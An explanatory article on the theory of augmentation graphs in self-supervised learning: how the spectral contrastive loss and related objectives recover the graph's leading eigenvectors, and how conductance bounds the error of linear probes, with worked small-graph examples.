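# Augmentation graphs and spectral connectivity: how labels spread through pretrained representations

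## What is an augmentation graph?

An augmentation graph is a network that links two inputs to a machine-learning model if both can arise as altered copies of the same original. Theorists use it to work out how a model with labels for some inputs will classify the others.

Developers commonly pretrain a model on a large collection of unlabelled inputs. This gives them a representation, a function f that turns each input x into a list of k numbers. They then fit a simple classifier on top of f with whatever labels they have, which often cover only some kinds of input. *Connect, Not Collapse* (Shen, Jones and colleagues, 2022) considers a classifier that tells clocks from butterflies. Pretraining used both sketches and photographs, but only the sketches have labels, and the classifier has to sort photographs. Which photographs it gets right depends on where pretraining has put them in relation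 to the sketches, and the augmentation graph is a way of calculating that.

### Views, edges and coordinates

Data augmentation means randomly altering an input in ways that should preserve its meaning, for example by cropping an image, blurring it or shifting its colours. Each altered copy is called a view, and A(x|x̄) is the probability that augmentation turns an original input x̄ into the view x. Two views drawn independently from the same original form a positive pair. Contrastive pretraining trains a network to give the two views in a positive pair similar representations and to keep the representations of randomly chosen views apart. *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss* (HaoChen, Wei and colleagues, 2021) introduced the augmentation graph in the form below to analyse this kind of pretraining.

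The nodes are all the views that augmentation can produce. The edge between views x and x' has the weight

w(x,x') = E[A(x|x̄) A(x'|x̄)],

where E averages over originals according to how often each occurs. In other words, pick an original at random and augment it twice: w(x,x') is the chance of getting x the first time and x' the second. The weights over all ordered pairs add up to 1. A crop of a cat and a crop of a dog have a weight of practically zero, because no single picture yields both. A close crop of a tyre is another matter, since many different cars could have produced it. In Zhang, Wang and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning*, such shared views are what draws the members of a class together. That paper uses a variant of the graph in which the originals are the nodes, with an edge wherever two originals have a view in common. HaoChen, Wei and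 colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Separability*, keep views as nodes but speak of a "positive-pair graph", because positive pairs can also come from sources other than augmentation.

The weight of a node, w(x), is the sum of w(x,x') over all x', which is also the probability that a random view is x. Dividing each edge weight by the node weights at its two ends, under a square root, gives the normalized adjacency matrix Ā, with entries

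Ā(x,x') = w(x,x') / √(w(x)w(x')).

The Laplacian is L = I − Ā, where I is the identity matrix. An eigenvector of L or Ā is a list of numbers, one per node, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the matrix, and the eigenvalue is the scaling factor. L and Ā have the same eigenvectors, and an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ for L has eigenvalue 1 − λ for Ā. The largest eigenvalues of Ā therefore correspond to the smallest eigenvalues of L. The symbol λ_i stands for the i-th smallest eigenvalue of L.

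What makes these eigenvectors useful is an identity that von Luxburg (2007), in *A Tutorial on Spectral Clustering*, gives among the basic properties of the Laplacian. For any list of numbers v, one per node,

vᵀLv = ½ Σ w(x,x') (v(x)/√w(x) − v(x')/√w(x'))².

When v is an eigenvector of length 1, the left side equals its eigenvalue λ. A small λ therefore means that the entries of v, once divided by √w(x), barely change across any heavy edge. *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* (2022) describes this in terms of views, where the eigenfunctions whose eigenvalue (in the Ā sense) is closest to 1 differ least between the two members of a positive pair.

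The k eigenvectors of Ā with the largest eigenvalues form the columns of a matrix, and the row for view x gives that view's k coordinates. Views that are closely connected in the graph get similar rows, apart from a scaling. HaoChen and colleagues proved in 2021 that minimizing the spectral contrastive loss, one contrastive objective, produces these rows, up to changes that make no difference to a linear classifier.

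That classifier is the linear probe, which leaves the representation frozen and learns one weight vector for each of the r classes. For a given view, it multiplies the representation by each weight vector and picks the class with the highest score. For an original, HaoChen and colleagues take the class predicted for the most views. Two kinds of change to the coordinates don't affect which predictions a probe can make. Multiplying a row by a positive number scales all its scores equally, so the same class still scores highest, and an invertible linear map of all the rows can be undone in the weights. Dividing each row by √w(x) is a change of the first kind, so it leaves the predictions the same.

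### Five views worked by hand

In a small example, three images are equally likely. Augmentation turns the first into view 1 or 2, the second into view 2 or 3, and the third into view 4 or 5, with probability 1/2 for each view. Only the first image can produce both view 1 and view 2, so the probability of drawing it and then getting views 1 and 2 in that order is w(1,2) = 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. Likewise, w(2,3) = w(4,5) = 1/12. A view can also pair with itself, since both draws may give the same view. That weight is 1/12 for views 1, 3, 4 and 5, but 2/12 for view 2, which two images can produce. No image can produce both view 1 and view 3, so w(1,3) = 0.

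Every diagonal entry of Ā comes to 1/2. The entries for the pairs 1–2 and 2–3 are (1/12)/√(1/6 × 1/3), or about 0.35, and the entry for 4–5 is 1/2. The eigenvalues of Ā are 1, 1, 1/2, 0 and 0, and those of L are 0, 0, 1/2, 1 and 1. The first three eigenvectors are:

| View | Node weight | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 1 | Eigenvalue 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 0.71 | 0 | 0 |
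| 3 | 1/6 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.71 |
| 4 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 0 | 0.71 | 0 |

The eigenvalue 1 appears twice because the graph has two disconnected groups, {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. Von Luxburg proves that the two counts match in general, and the identity above shows why. If λ = 0, every term of the sum must be zero, so the rescaled numbers must be equal across every edge and therefore along every path. Each group then has a single constant, which can be chosen independently of the others, so there are exactly as many independent solutions as groups.

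If we keep k = 2 coordinates and divide each row by √w(x), views 1, 2 and 3 all land on (1.22, 0), and views 4 and 5 land on (0, 1.73). If we then label view 1 "clock" and view 4 "butterfly", a probe that classifies both correctly will also classify views 2 and 3 as clocks and view 5 as a butterfly. View 3 gets its label even though it has no edge to view 1, because view 2 connects them. The third eigenvector is positive on view 1 and negative on view 3. It would help distinguish the first two images, but not clocks from butterflies.

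### Conductance and random walks

The conductance of a group of nodes is the share of the group's edge weight that leaves the group. For {1, 2, 3} it is zero. For {1, 2} it is (1/12)/(1/2), or 1/6, and for view 1 alone it is 1/2.

A random walk on the graph steps from view x to view x' with probability w(x,x')/w(x). If the walk starts inside a group, at each node with probability proportional to its weight, the group's conductance is the probability that the walk is outside the group after one step. From view 1, the walk stays put with probability 1/2 and moves to view 2 with probability 1/2. From view 2, it moves to view 3 with probability 1/4. For a walk that starts at view 1, the probability of being at view 3 after one, two, three and four steps is 0, 1/8, 3/16 and 7/32, and it approaches 1/4 in the long run. The gap to 1/4 halves with each step, and this factor of 1/2 is the third eigenvalue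 of Ā. The walk never reaches view 4.

Powers of Ā contain these many-step probabilities, up to a rescaling by node weights, and HaoChen and colleagues rely on this in their 2022 proofs. The 2021 paper also uses the walk to interpret its main assumption, which roughly requires the walk to mix thoroughly within a class long before it mixes across the whole population.

Real classes are seldom completely cut off from each other. Suppose that one image in 25 is ambiguous and yields views 3 and 4, and that the three original images share the remaining probability equally. The new edge between views 3 and 4 has weight 0.01. The group {1, 2, 3} now holds 0.66 of all edge weight and {4, 5} holds 0.34, so their conductances are about 1.5% and 2.9%. λ₂ cannot exceed the sum of these conductances, which is known as the normalized cut. It has therefore risen from 0 to at most 0.045, leaving only one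 eigenvalue of exactly 0. The graph is now connected, but in the eigenvector coordinates it still forms two tight groups far apart, so the new edge would barely affect a probe.

### The graph of a population and the graph of a dataset

The theory uses the graph of the whole population, meaning every input that could turn up, because it would not work on the graph of an actual dataset. Two photographs in a training set almost never yield exactly the same view after cropping, blurring and colour shifting, so a graph built from the training set alone splits into a separate piece for each photograph. The population graph is also very sparse, since most pairs of views are unrelated, but it contains the intermediate cases. In HaoChen and colleagues' example, two French bulldogs that look quite different are linked by a sequence of other French bulldogs, each close to the next, some of which may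 not appear in any training set. Suppose the five-view graph had a fourth image that gives views 3 and 6. A dataset that contains the first and fourth images but not the second has no link between them, whereas in the population the second image links them.

A low contrastive training loss is useful only if views of different images overlap, or if something else keeps similar images together. Zhang and colleagues describe an encoder for the case where no two images share a view. It scatters the training images at random over a sphere and puts all views of one image on the same spot. This encoder achieves the lowest possible contrastive loss, but with enough images, a classifier built on it does barely better than guessing.

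The eigenvector matrix has one row for every possible view, which is far too many to store, so a neural network computes each row from the view itself. Because the network has limited flexibility, what it learns from a finite dataset carries over to views outside that dataset. In 2021, HaoChen and colleagues proved a bound in which the number of unlabelled examples needed grows polynomially with a measure of the network family's complexity and does not depend on the number of nodes. The bound assumes that the family contains a function that minimizes the loss on the full population, so the result depends heavily on the network. Researchers also disagree about whether real augmentations overlap enough, even across a whole population.

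### Where the idea comes from

The mathematics is much older than contrastive learning. Spectral clustering, which uses a graph's eigenvectors to divide data into groups, dates to work by Donath and Hoffman and by Fiedler in 1973, and became popular in machine learning around 2000. The usual method is to connect data points that lie close together, compute the first k eigenvectors of the graph's Laplacian, make them the columns of a matrix, and run a standard clustering algorithm that treats each row as a new point. As von Luxburg explains, cutting a graph into balanced pieces while severing as little edge weight as possible is too hard to do exactly, and the eigenvectors solve a relaxed version of this problem. She warns that the relaxed answer can be arbitrarily worse than the best cut.

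Graph-based label propagation is the other ancestor, and it uses labels from the start. *Semi-Supervised Learning Using Gaussian Fields and Harmonic Functions* (Zhu, Ghahramani and Lafferty, 2003) fixes the scores of the labelled nodes at 0 or 1 and gives every other node the weighted average of its neighbours' scores. Each score is the probability that a random walk from that node reaches a node labelled 1 before one labelled 0. On the five-view graph, with view 1 labelled 1 and view 4 labelled 0, views 2 and 3 score 1 and view 5 scores 0, in agreement with the probe. The method is still in use, and *DynLP* (Shovan, Khanda and colleagues, 2026) speeds it up for data that arrive in batches. Both ancestors work on a graph of the available data, usually with edges based on distance. The augmentation graph instead takes its nodes from the population and its edges from augmentation, and a trained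 network extends the labels to new inputs.

### Source, target and weak supervisor

The labeled inputs are called the source, and the unlabeled inputs on which the classifier is tested are called the target. In the opening example, sketches are the source and photographs are the target.

Sometimes the labels come from a weak supervisor, a less capable model or a simple rule whose labels for the student (the model in training) may be wrong or missing. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, use a rule for sorting texts by sentiment: a text containing "incredible" is positive, one containing "horrible" is negative, and on any other text the rule abstains. Texts with one of the two words are the covered inputs, and all the rest are uncovered. The student trains only on the covered inputs, which makes them a source and the uncovered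 ones a target, with the complication that some source labels are false. (A customer may well complain of an incredible waste of money.)

Coverage expansion is the student's good performance on the uncovered inputs, and it is not guaranteed. Lang and colleagues point out that if the student only counts words, it can match the rule perfectly by putting all its weight on "incredible" and "horrible", which leaves it no basis for classifying a text that contains neither. A linear probe on a pretrained sentence representation, trained on the same labels, does reasonably well on those texts.

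## Which kinds of pretraining recover the eigenvectors of the graph?

A probe can classify texts that contain neither keyword only by using information that pretraining put into the sentence representation. Theorists know exactly what the spectral contrastive loss puts there, namely the leading eigenvectors of the augmentation graph. They know less about most other objectives, including those used to train large language models.

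### From a matrix to a loss

Suppose for a moment that the graph is small enough to write down. Let F be a matrix with a row of k numbers for each view, and choose F so that FFᵀ is as close as possible to Ā:

min ‖Ā − FFᵀ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. FFᵀ has rank at most k, so this is a low-rank approximation problem, which Eckart and Young solved in 1936. The columns of the best F are the k leading eigenvectors of Ā, each multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue, √(1 − λ_i). Any rotation of the k coordinates is equally good, because FFᵀ contains only inner products between rows, and rotation preserves those.

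For a real population, a neural network f has to supply the rows, so HaoChen and colleagues wrote the row for view x as √w(x)·f(x). The squared error becomes

Σ ( w(x,x')/√(w(x)w(x')) − √(w(x)w(x')) f(x)ᵀf(x') )²,

summed over all ordered pairs of views. Multiplying out the square gives, for each pair,

w(x,x')²/(w(x)w(x')) − 2w(x,x') f(x)ᵀf(x') + w(x)w(x') (f(x)ᵀf(x'))².

The first term depends only on the graph, so training can ignore it. In the second, w(x,x') is the probability of drawing x and x' as a positive pair, so the sum is −2 times the average inner product over positive pairs. In the third, w(x)w(x') is the probability of drawing x and x' independently, so the sum is the average squared inner product over random pairs. What remains is the spectral contrastive loss:

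L(f) = −2E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)] + E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²],

where x⁺ is a second view of the same original and x⁻ is a view drawn independently. Both averages can come from samples, so nobody ever has to compute an edge weight. In each training step, the program takes a batch of images, makes two views of each, and averages the first term over matching views and the second over views of different images.

The five-view graph gives a check. With k = 2, the loss is lowest when f puts views 1, 2 and 3 at (1.22, 0) and views 4 and 5 at (0, 1.73), the same points as before, and its value there is −2. If f gave every view the same vector of length 1, the loss would be −1, since that captures only one of the two eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1. With k = 3 the loss falls to −2.25, and every inner product f(x)ᵀf(x') equals

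w(x,x')/(w(x)w(x')),

which is how many times likelier x and x' are to turn up as a positive pair than as two independent draws. For views 1 and 3 this ratio is 0. With k = 2, however, f(1)ᵀf(3) is 1.5, even though the two views never form a positive pair. As an approximation of the graph that is an error, but it is a useful one, because it puts view 3 in the same place as view 1 and so passes on the label.

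The trained f(x) is the eigenvector row for x divided by √w(x), with each coordinate i multiplied by √(1 − λ_i) and possibly one rotation applied to all the rows. HaoChen and colleagues show in a lemma that none of these changes affects what a linear probe can predict.

### The loss in practice

In 2021 HaoChen and colleagues trained ResNets, a standard type of image network, with this loss and fitted linear probes. The table compares the probes' accuracy, in percent, with that of the leading methods of the time.

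| Dataset and length of pretraining | Spectral | SimCLR | SimSiam | BYOL | MoCo v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 100 epochs | 66.97 | 66.5 | 68.1 | 66.5 | 67.4 |
| CIFAR-10, 800 epochs | 92.07 | 90.60 | 91.40 | – | – |
| CIFAR-100, 800 epochs | 66.18 | 63.88 | 65.87 | – | – |
| Tiny-ImageNet, 800 epochs | 49.86 | 48.12 | 46.76 | – | – |

These figures are now dated, but at the time they showed that an objective chosen for its mathematical properties was also practical. It worked on ImageNet with batches of only 384 images and without the tricks that some other methods needed to keep training from collapsing.

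These results are weaker evidence that the networks had found the eigenvectors, because the probes read a layer below the ones that compute f, and the last step of f projected its output onto a sphere of fixed radius. The radius affected accuracy, which on Tiny-ImageNet after 800 epochs was 40.82%, 49.86% and 47.84% for squared radii of 1, 3 and 10. Varıcı, Tsai and colleagues (2025), in *Eigenfunction Extraction for Ordered Representation Learning*, found that a similar normalization improved accuracy by about 10% on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They also point out that the minimizers of the normalized loss no longer correspond to the true eigenvectors. In the five-view graph, for example, the solution has vectors of length 1.22 and 1.73, which can't all lie on one sphere centered at the origin.

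### Relatives of the spectral loss

SimCLR's loss belongs to a family called InfoNCE. For a positive pair and n views of other images, it is

−f(x)ᵀf(x⁺) + log( exp(f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)) + Σ exp(f(x)ᵀf(x_i)) ).

SimCLR's loss becomes the spectral loss, up to constant factors, if we drop the positive pair from the second term and replace the logarithm of summed exponentials with an average of squares. According to Varıcı and colleagues, *Contrastive Learning Can Find An Optimal Basis For Approximately View-Invariant Functions* showed that SimCLR's loss also approximates the ratio w(x,x')/(w(x)w(x')), but through an exponential, so the inner products approximate the logarithm of the ratio. Taking the logarithm of every entry generally changes a matrix's eigenvectors, and for a pair like views 1 and 3, whose ratio is zero, the logarithm is minus infinity. SimCLR therefore learns from the same graph, but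 the low-rank argument doesn't show that it finds the same coordinates.

Another relative has no negative pairs at all. In 2022 HaoChen and colleagues studied the loss

L_σ(f) = E‖f(x) − f(x⁺)‖² + σ‖E[f(x)f(x)ᵀ] − I‖².

The first term pulls positive pairs together. The second penalizes coordinates that are correlated or whose average square differs from 1, which stops the network from giving every view the same vector. The paper describes the loss as similar in spirit to Barlow Twins, which also decorrelates coordinates. Expanding the first term gives 2E‖f(x)‖² − 2E[f(x)ᵀf(x⁺)], and expanding the second, with σ = 1, gives E[(f(x)ᵀf(x⁻))²] − 2E‖f(x)‖² + k. The terms in ‖f(x)‖² cancel, leaving the spectral contrastive loss plus the constant k, so pushing random pairs apart has the same effect as decorrelating the coordinates.

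For any σ above λ_k, the best f spans the k leading eigenvectors, and the average square of its i-th coordinate is 1 − λ_i/σ. As σ grows, these averages all approach 1 and the penalty becomes a strict constraint. VICReg imposes a loose version of that constraint. These derivations do not cover BYOL and SimSiam, which avoid collapse by treating the two views asymmetrically. SimSiam, for example, blocks the gradient through one view.

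### Contextures: beyond augmented images

Nothing in the derivation required x and x' to be pictures, or augmentation to be the source of the pairs. Zhai, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextures*, start from any input x that comes with a second variable c, which they call its context. The context may be an altered copy of the input, a label, a caption or a near neighbour in a dataset. The joint distribution of x and c defines an operator T, which takes a function g of the context and returns its average given the input:

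(Tg)(x) = E[g(c) | x].

If there are finitely many inputs and contexts, T is a table of the probabilities P(c|x), with a row for each input and a column for each context. Its singular value decomposition consists of pairs of functions, one on inputs and one on contexts, such that T turns the function on contexts into its partner multiplied by a singular value. An encoder "learns the contexture" if its k coordinates span the same space as the k functions on inputs with the largest singular values, leaving out the constant function, which a probe can supply through its intercept.

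When the context is an augmented view, the squared singular values are the eigenvalues of Ā. The functions on contexts are the eigenvectors of Ā divided by √w(x), and the corresponding functions on inputs are eigenvectors of the variant graph whose nodes are the originals. In the five-view example, consider a random walk that goes from an original to one of its views, then to an original that could have produced that view. From the first image, the walk returns to the first image with probability 3/4 and reaches the second with probability 1/4. From the third image, it always returns to the third. The 3 × 3 matrix of these probabilities has eigenvalues 1, 1 and 1/2, which are the non-zero eigenvalues of the 5 × 5 matrix Ā.

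Zhai and colleagues prove that a network learns the contexture if it is trained to minimize the spectral contrastive loss or to pull positive pairs together under a strict decorrelation constraint. They prove similar theorems for supervised training with squared error and for denoising, in which a network reconstructs an input from a corrupted copy. In those two cases, the loss adds its own weighting. For example, when a classifier is trained on classes of unequal size, the larger classes have more influence over which directions count as leading.

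The framework also explains how strong an augmentation should be. If the context is the input itself, every input is isolated and all the singular values are 1, so they don't rank any direction above another. If the context is independent of the input, every input is linked to every other in proportion to its frequency, and only the constant function has a nonzero singular value. Useful contexts lie between these extremes. On two small medical and credit datasets, prediction error rose towards both.

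These theorems describe the exact minimizer of a loss, which a real network may not reach. Zhai and colleagues measured the gap on the abalone dataset, a small table of shellfish measurements for which they could compute the true functions directly. The context of each data point was one of its 30 nearest neighbours, and they trained networks with VICReg to produce 128 coordinates. For the best network sizes, the alignment between the learned and true spaces was about 0.9, where 1 is perfect. With three layers, alignment peaked at a width of 512 and then declined. Wider networks can represent more functions, so Zhai and colleagues suspect that these networks were harder to train. They also argue that making a model bigger brings diminishing returns once it is well aligned, but an experiment on one small dataset is weak evidence for a claim about large models.

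### Putting the eigenvectors in order

An encoder can span the right space even if each of its coordinates mixes several eigenvectors. HaoChen and colleagues' lemma shows that this mixing doesn't change how well the best possible probe performs. But people who fit probes on few labels usually penalize large weights to avoid overfitting, and Varıcı and colleagues point out that this penalty treats all coordinates alike when it should be heavier on those with small eigenvalues. Adjusting the penalty this way requires knowing which eigenvector each coordinate corresponds to.

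Two practical methods can recover the individual eigenvectors. Joint nesting changes the training loss to a sum of k versions, the first on coordinate 1 alone, the next on coordinates 1 and 2, and so on, so that the first few coordinates have to be the best possible set of their size. The Rayleigh–Ritz method works on a finished model. It makes the coordinates uncorrelated and equal in scale, then averages the product of coordinate i of one view and coordinate j of the other over positive pairs, which gives a k × k matrix. If the encoder has learned the space spanned by the leading eigenvectors of Ā, this matrix has the leading eigenvalues of Ā as its own, and its eigenvectors show how to combine the coordinates to recover the eigenvectors of Ā. A researcher can therefore estimate the leading eigenvalues of a graph that is far too big to write down.

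Varıcı and colleagues tested both methods on artificial problems with known answers. In one, they built a kernel from ten Legendre polynomials and tried to recover the leading five. The spectral contrastive loss with joint nesting had a mean squared error of 0.109, while VICReg's best was 0.480. They attribute the difference to VICReg's biased estimates of the correlations. They also cut 512-coordinate representations to between 4 and 256 coordinates on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette. Keeping the coordinates with the largest eigenvalues generally worked at least as well as training a separate network of the smaller size. The exception was Rayleigh–Ritz applied to the spectral loss on ImageNette, where the eigenvalues fell off slowly, so every cut lost useful information. They suspect the normalization was responsible.

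### Filling in what is hidden

Language models learn by predicting missing text, without explicit positive pairs. The closest theory began with images. A masked autoencoder hides part of an image and trains a network to reconstruct it from the visible part. *How Mask Matters* (2022) represents this as a graph with visible parts on one side and hidden parts on the other, where an edge joins two parts that can come from the same image. If two visible parts can both go with the same hidden part, the network has to give similar answers for both, and training draws them together as though they were a positive pair. The edge weight between visible parts v and v' is

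E[M(v|h) M(v'|h)],

where M(v|h) is the probability of v given the hidden part h. This is the formula for the augmentation graph, with the hidden part in place of the original. *A Theoretical Framework for Masked Pretraining (MPT)* (2026) uses the same construction.

Both papers prove that a low reconstruction loss forces the network to align these implicit pairs. This bound holds in only one direction and does not by itself show that the leading eigenvectors minimize the loss. *Understanding Masked Autoencoders From a Local Contrastive Perspective* (2023) objects that treating masking as the alignment of whole views rests on certain assumptions. It rewrites the loss as an alignment of small patches, comparing the network's predictions for the same patch under two maskings of an image. The paper does agree that masking matters. An ordinary autoencoder, which reconstructs an image with nothing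 hidden, learns much worse representations, so reconstruction alone can't explain why masked autoencoders succeed.

### What joins two texts?

Edges between texts can be defined in several ways. The doctoral thesis *Contextures* (Zhai, 2025) joins two texts if masking can turn both into the same incomplete text. This is the natural graph for BERT, a language model trained to fill in masked words. In this graph, "The film was superb" and "The film was dreadful" are neighbours, because hiding the last word makes them identical. That edge is bad for classifying reviews by sentiment because it joins texts with opposite labels.

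Models like GPT predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, the prefix. That is a classification task with the prefix as the input and the next token as the label. Zhai and colleagues' theorem for classification allows labels to be random, so it applies here if the model trains with squared error. The k numbers just below the model's output layer then span the leading eigenfunctions of

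Σ P(t|u) P(t|u'),

where the sum is over tokens t. This is the probability that prefixes u and u', each continued once at random, get the same next token. Common tokens have an outsized influence, since many pairs of prefixes match only because "the" can follow both. The paper's theorem for regression shows how to correct this: divide the training target for each token by the square root of the token's frequency. The edge weight between two prefixes is then

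w(u,u') = E[P(u|t) P(u'|t)],

where E averages over tokens according to their frequency. Again this is the formula for the augmentation graph, with the next token in place of the original image. Pick a token at random, and then pick two prefixes that it might have followed.

Suppose there are three equally likely prefixes. "The capital of France is" always continues with "Paris", "She took the train to" continues with "Paris" or "Rome" equally often, and "Three plus four equals" always continues with "seven". The edge between the first two has weight 1/9, and the third has no edge to either. The first two are about different things and are linked only because "Paris" can follow both.

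Zhai's thesis models GPT differently, treating a complete text as the input and its first few tokens as the context. Two texts share an edge if they start with the same tokens, and the full graph is a weighted sum of the graphs for each prefix length. The thesis proves that a simplified training scheme recovers the leading eigenfunctions of this graph. In this scheme, each prefix length has a separate encoder, and the encoding of the prefix is trained to match that of the whole text. Actual GPT models use a single network and predict one token at a time, so the result applies to them only by analogy.

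### Cross-entropy and large language models

These theorems also don't cover the cross-entropy loss that real language models train with, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. Zhai's results are for squared losses, and the thesis lists cross-entropy and SimCLR's loss as open problems.

Other researchers have kept cross-entropy and simplified the network instead. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) lets each prefix have any representation, as if the model looked it up in a table. As training continues, the dominant part of the solution comes to depend only on which tokens ever follow each prefix, not on how often they do. Prefixes with the same set of possible next tokens end up at the same point once projected onto a suitable subspace. Experiments on synthetic data and small real datasets confirmed this. *Geometry of Semantics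 in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) builds on this kind of result by applying a singular value decomposition to a centred table of which words follow which contexts. It finds that concepts the text never labels emerge as the leading components.

So something like the leading eigenvectors does appear under cross-entropy, but the table records which continuations occur in the training text, whereas the graph above weights them by probability. The difference is large for long prefixes. Almost every passage of a few hundred words occurs only once in a corpus, so its row in the table contains a single next word, and the rows of two paraphrases that continue with different words don't overlap. The graph of an image dataset has the same problem, because no two photographs share a view. A real network presumably compensates by giving similar prefixes similar representations, but a theory that lets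 each prefix have any representation can't account for this.

*Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), which treats next-token and masked-token prediction in a single statistical framework, says the reasons for their broad usefulness are not fully understood. Applying the theory to a large language model therefore means assuming that the model's representation approximates the leading eigenvectors of some graph of texts, and guessing which graph. If the edges come from masking a single word, two reviews that differ only in the word that gives the verdict are close neighbours. If the edges come from shared continuations, the same reviews may be much further apart, since "I'll be back next week" is more likely to follow the positive review than the negative one.

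## When do a few labels determine the rest of a connected group?

A representation built from the leading eigenvectors puts closely connected views near one another, so a few labels in a group should be enough to classify the rest. HaoChen and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021. Their theorem bounds the error of the best linear probe in terms of how rarely the augmentation graph's edges join different classes and how much edge weight one must cut to divide the graph into many groups.

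### Two assumptions about the graph

The first assumption is that augmentation leaves the class recognizable, meaning that some classifier g can predict the class of the original from a view alone with error at most ε. Nobody has to know g or be able to train it. The error ε is small when originals from different classes rarely yield the same view. In the five-view graph with the ambiguous image added, that image makes up one image in 25 and yields views 3 and 4 equally often. Whichever class it belongs to, g misclassifies one of its two views, so ε = 1/25 × 1/2 = 0.02.

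The second assumption limits the number of separate groups. Each way of dividing the nodes into m groups has a highest conductance among its groups, and h_m is the lowest such value over all divisions. A graph with m disconnected groups has h_m = 0, but dividing it into m + 1 groups means splitting a connected group, so h_{m+1} is larger. HaoChen and colleagues assume that h_{m+1} is at least some positive number h, which roughly means that the graph has at most m clusters. In the original five-view graph, h_2 = 0 and h_3 = 1/2, because any division of five views into three groups leaves at least one view alone, and a view alone has a conductance of 1/2.

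HaoChen and colleagues did not measure ε and h for photographs, but they expect ε to be tiny and h to be small, though much larger than ε.

Under these assumptions, suppose that k is at least 2r and that the representation minimizes the spectral contrastive loss on the whole population. The best linear probe then misclassifies a share of originals of order at most

ε log k / h², with h = h_⌊k/2⌋,

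where ⌊k/2⌋ is k/2 rounded down. If no edge crosses between classes and h is positive, the probe makes no mistakes.

### Why a linear probe can fit the labels

The proof is easiest to follow with two classes, so that g(x) is 0 or 1. Let u be the list of numbers √w(x)·g(x), one per view. By the identity for the Laplacian given earlier,

uᵀLu = ½ Σ w(x,x')(g(x) − g(x'))².

The sum is the probability that g assigns different classes to two views of the same original. This can happen only if g misclassifies at least one of them, so the probability is at most 2ε, and uᵀLu is at most ε.

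Now write u as a combination of the eigenvectors of L, u = c_1v_1 + c_2v_2 + …, where each v_i has length 1. Then uᵀLu = λ_1c_1² + λ_2c_2² + …, and no term is negative. From term k + 1 onwards, every eigenvalue is at least λ_{k+1}, so

λ_{k+1}(c_{k+1}² + c_{k+2}² + …) ≤ ε.

The bracket is the squared length of the part of u that lies outside the first k eigenvectors. The rest of u is a weighted sum of those k eigenvectors, which is the kind of score a linear probe computes. So some linear probe has scores that match g with a mean squared error of at most ε/λ_{k+1} over random views.

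For example, if ε = 0.01 and λ_{k+1} = 0.2, the mean squared error is at most 0.05. Suppose the probe predicts class 1 whenever its score exceeds 1/2. Each misclassified view then has a squared error of at least 1/4, so the probe misclassifies at most 0.05/0.25 = 20% of views.

That 20% measures disagreement with g, which is itself sometimes wrong. For any number of classes, HaoChen and colleagues bound the share of views that the probe misclassifies by 4ε/λ_{k+1} + 8ε, which is 28% here. The prediction for an original is a vote over its views, and it can be wrong only if at least half of those views are misclassified. The share of misclassified originals is therefore at most twice the share of misclassified views, which gives a bound of 56% here.

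These constants are loose. In the five-view graph with the ambiguous image, λ_3 is 1/2, so under the two-class argument, up to 4 × 0.02/0.5, or 16%, of views could be on the wrong side, but two coordinates separate views 1, 2 and 3 from views 4 and 5 perfectly. The theorem is more useful for identifying which graph properties matter than for predicting an error rate.

### From eigenvalues to cuts

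The last step replaces λ_{k+1} with a statement about cuts. Lee, Oveis Gharan and Trevisan (2011), in *Multi-way spectral partitioning and higher-order Cheeger inequalities*, proved that a graph has k eigenvalues close to zero if and only if its nodes divide into k groups of low conductance. *On Learning the Structure of Clusters in Graphs* (2022) gives the inequality as

λ_k/2 ≤ h_k ≤ O(k³)√λ_k.

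The left side means that k nearly separate groups force k small eigenvalues. The theorem relies on the right side, which rules out a small eigenvalue when every division into k groups includes one with high conductance. Its factor of k³ would make the result very weak for large k, but Lee and colleagues showed that the factor drops to √(log k) if we look for only half as many groups. There are always at least k/2 disjoint groups with conductance of order at most √(λ_k log k). HaoChen and colleagues use a closely related result, which is why their theorem contains a logarithm, a square and ⌊k/2⌋ in place of k.

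The square matters most for groups that are connected only through long chains. In a chain of n equally linked views, the lowest conductance of any cut is about 1/n, but λ_2 is only about 1/n², because a random walk takes around n² steps to cross the chain. The guarantee therefore weakens as it takes more intermediate bulldogs to link two very different ones.

Zhang and colleagues measure connectivity differently, using the second-largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix. A smaller value means a closer link between pretraining loss and downstream accuracy. But a single eigenvalue can only measure how well a graph is connected as a whole. For the whole five-view graph it equals 1, the worst possible value, even though two coordinates and two labels are enough to classify every view correctly.

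### How many coordinates, and where the labels must go

If k is smaller than the number of separate groups, λ_{k+1} is close to zero and the bound is useless. Classification can also fail, as the five-view graph shows with k = 1. One minimizer of the spectral contrastive loss puts views 1, 2 and 3 at 1.22 and views 4 and 5 at 0. HaoChen and colleagues' probe has no intercept, so it gives views 4 and 5 a score of 0 for every class and can't classify them.

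In the theorem, k > 2m is enough for a graph with at most m clusters. The clusters don't have to match the classes. The class "dog" can consist of several breeds that share no views, as long as few edges lead from any of them to cats. An earlier theory of pseudolabelling, in which a model trains on its own guesses, needed each class to be one cluster. HaoChen and colleagues avoid this requirement because their pretraining doesn't need a list of classes.

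The theorem guarantees that a good probe exists, but training still has to find it from labels. Suppose the five-view graph gains a third disconnected group, views 6 and 7, and k = 3. The new group lies along a third axis, at right angles to the other two. Labels on views 1 and 4 determine how the probe should weight the first two axes, but they don't constrain its weights on the third. If training penalizes large weights, the third-axis weights stay at zero, and views 6 and 7 again score 0 for every class. Each separate group therefore needs its own label unless edges connect it to a labelled group.

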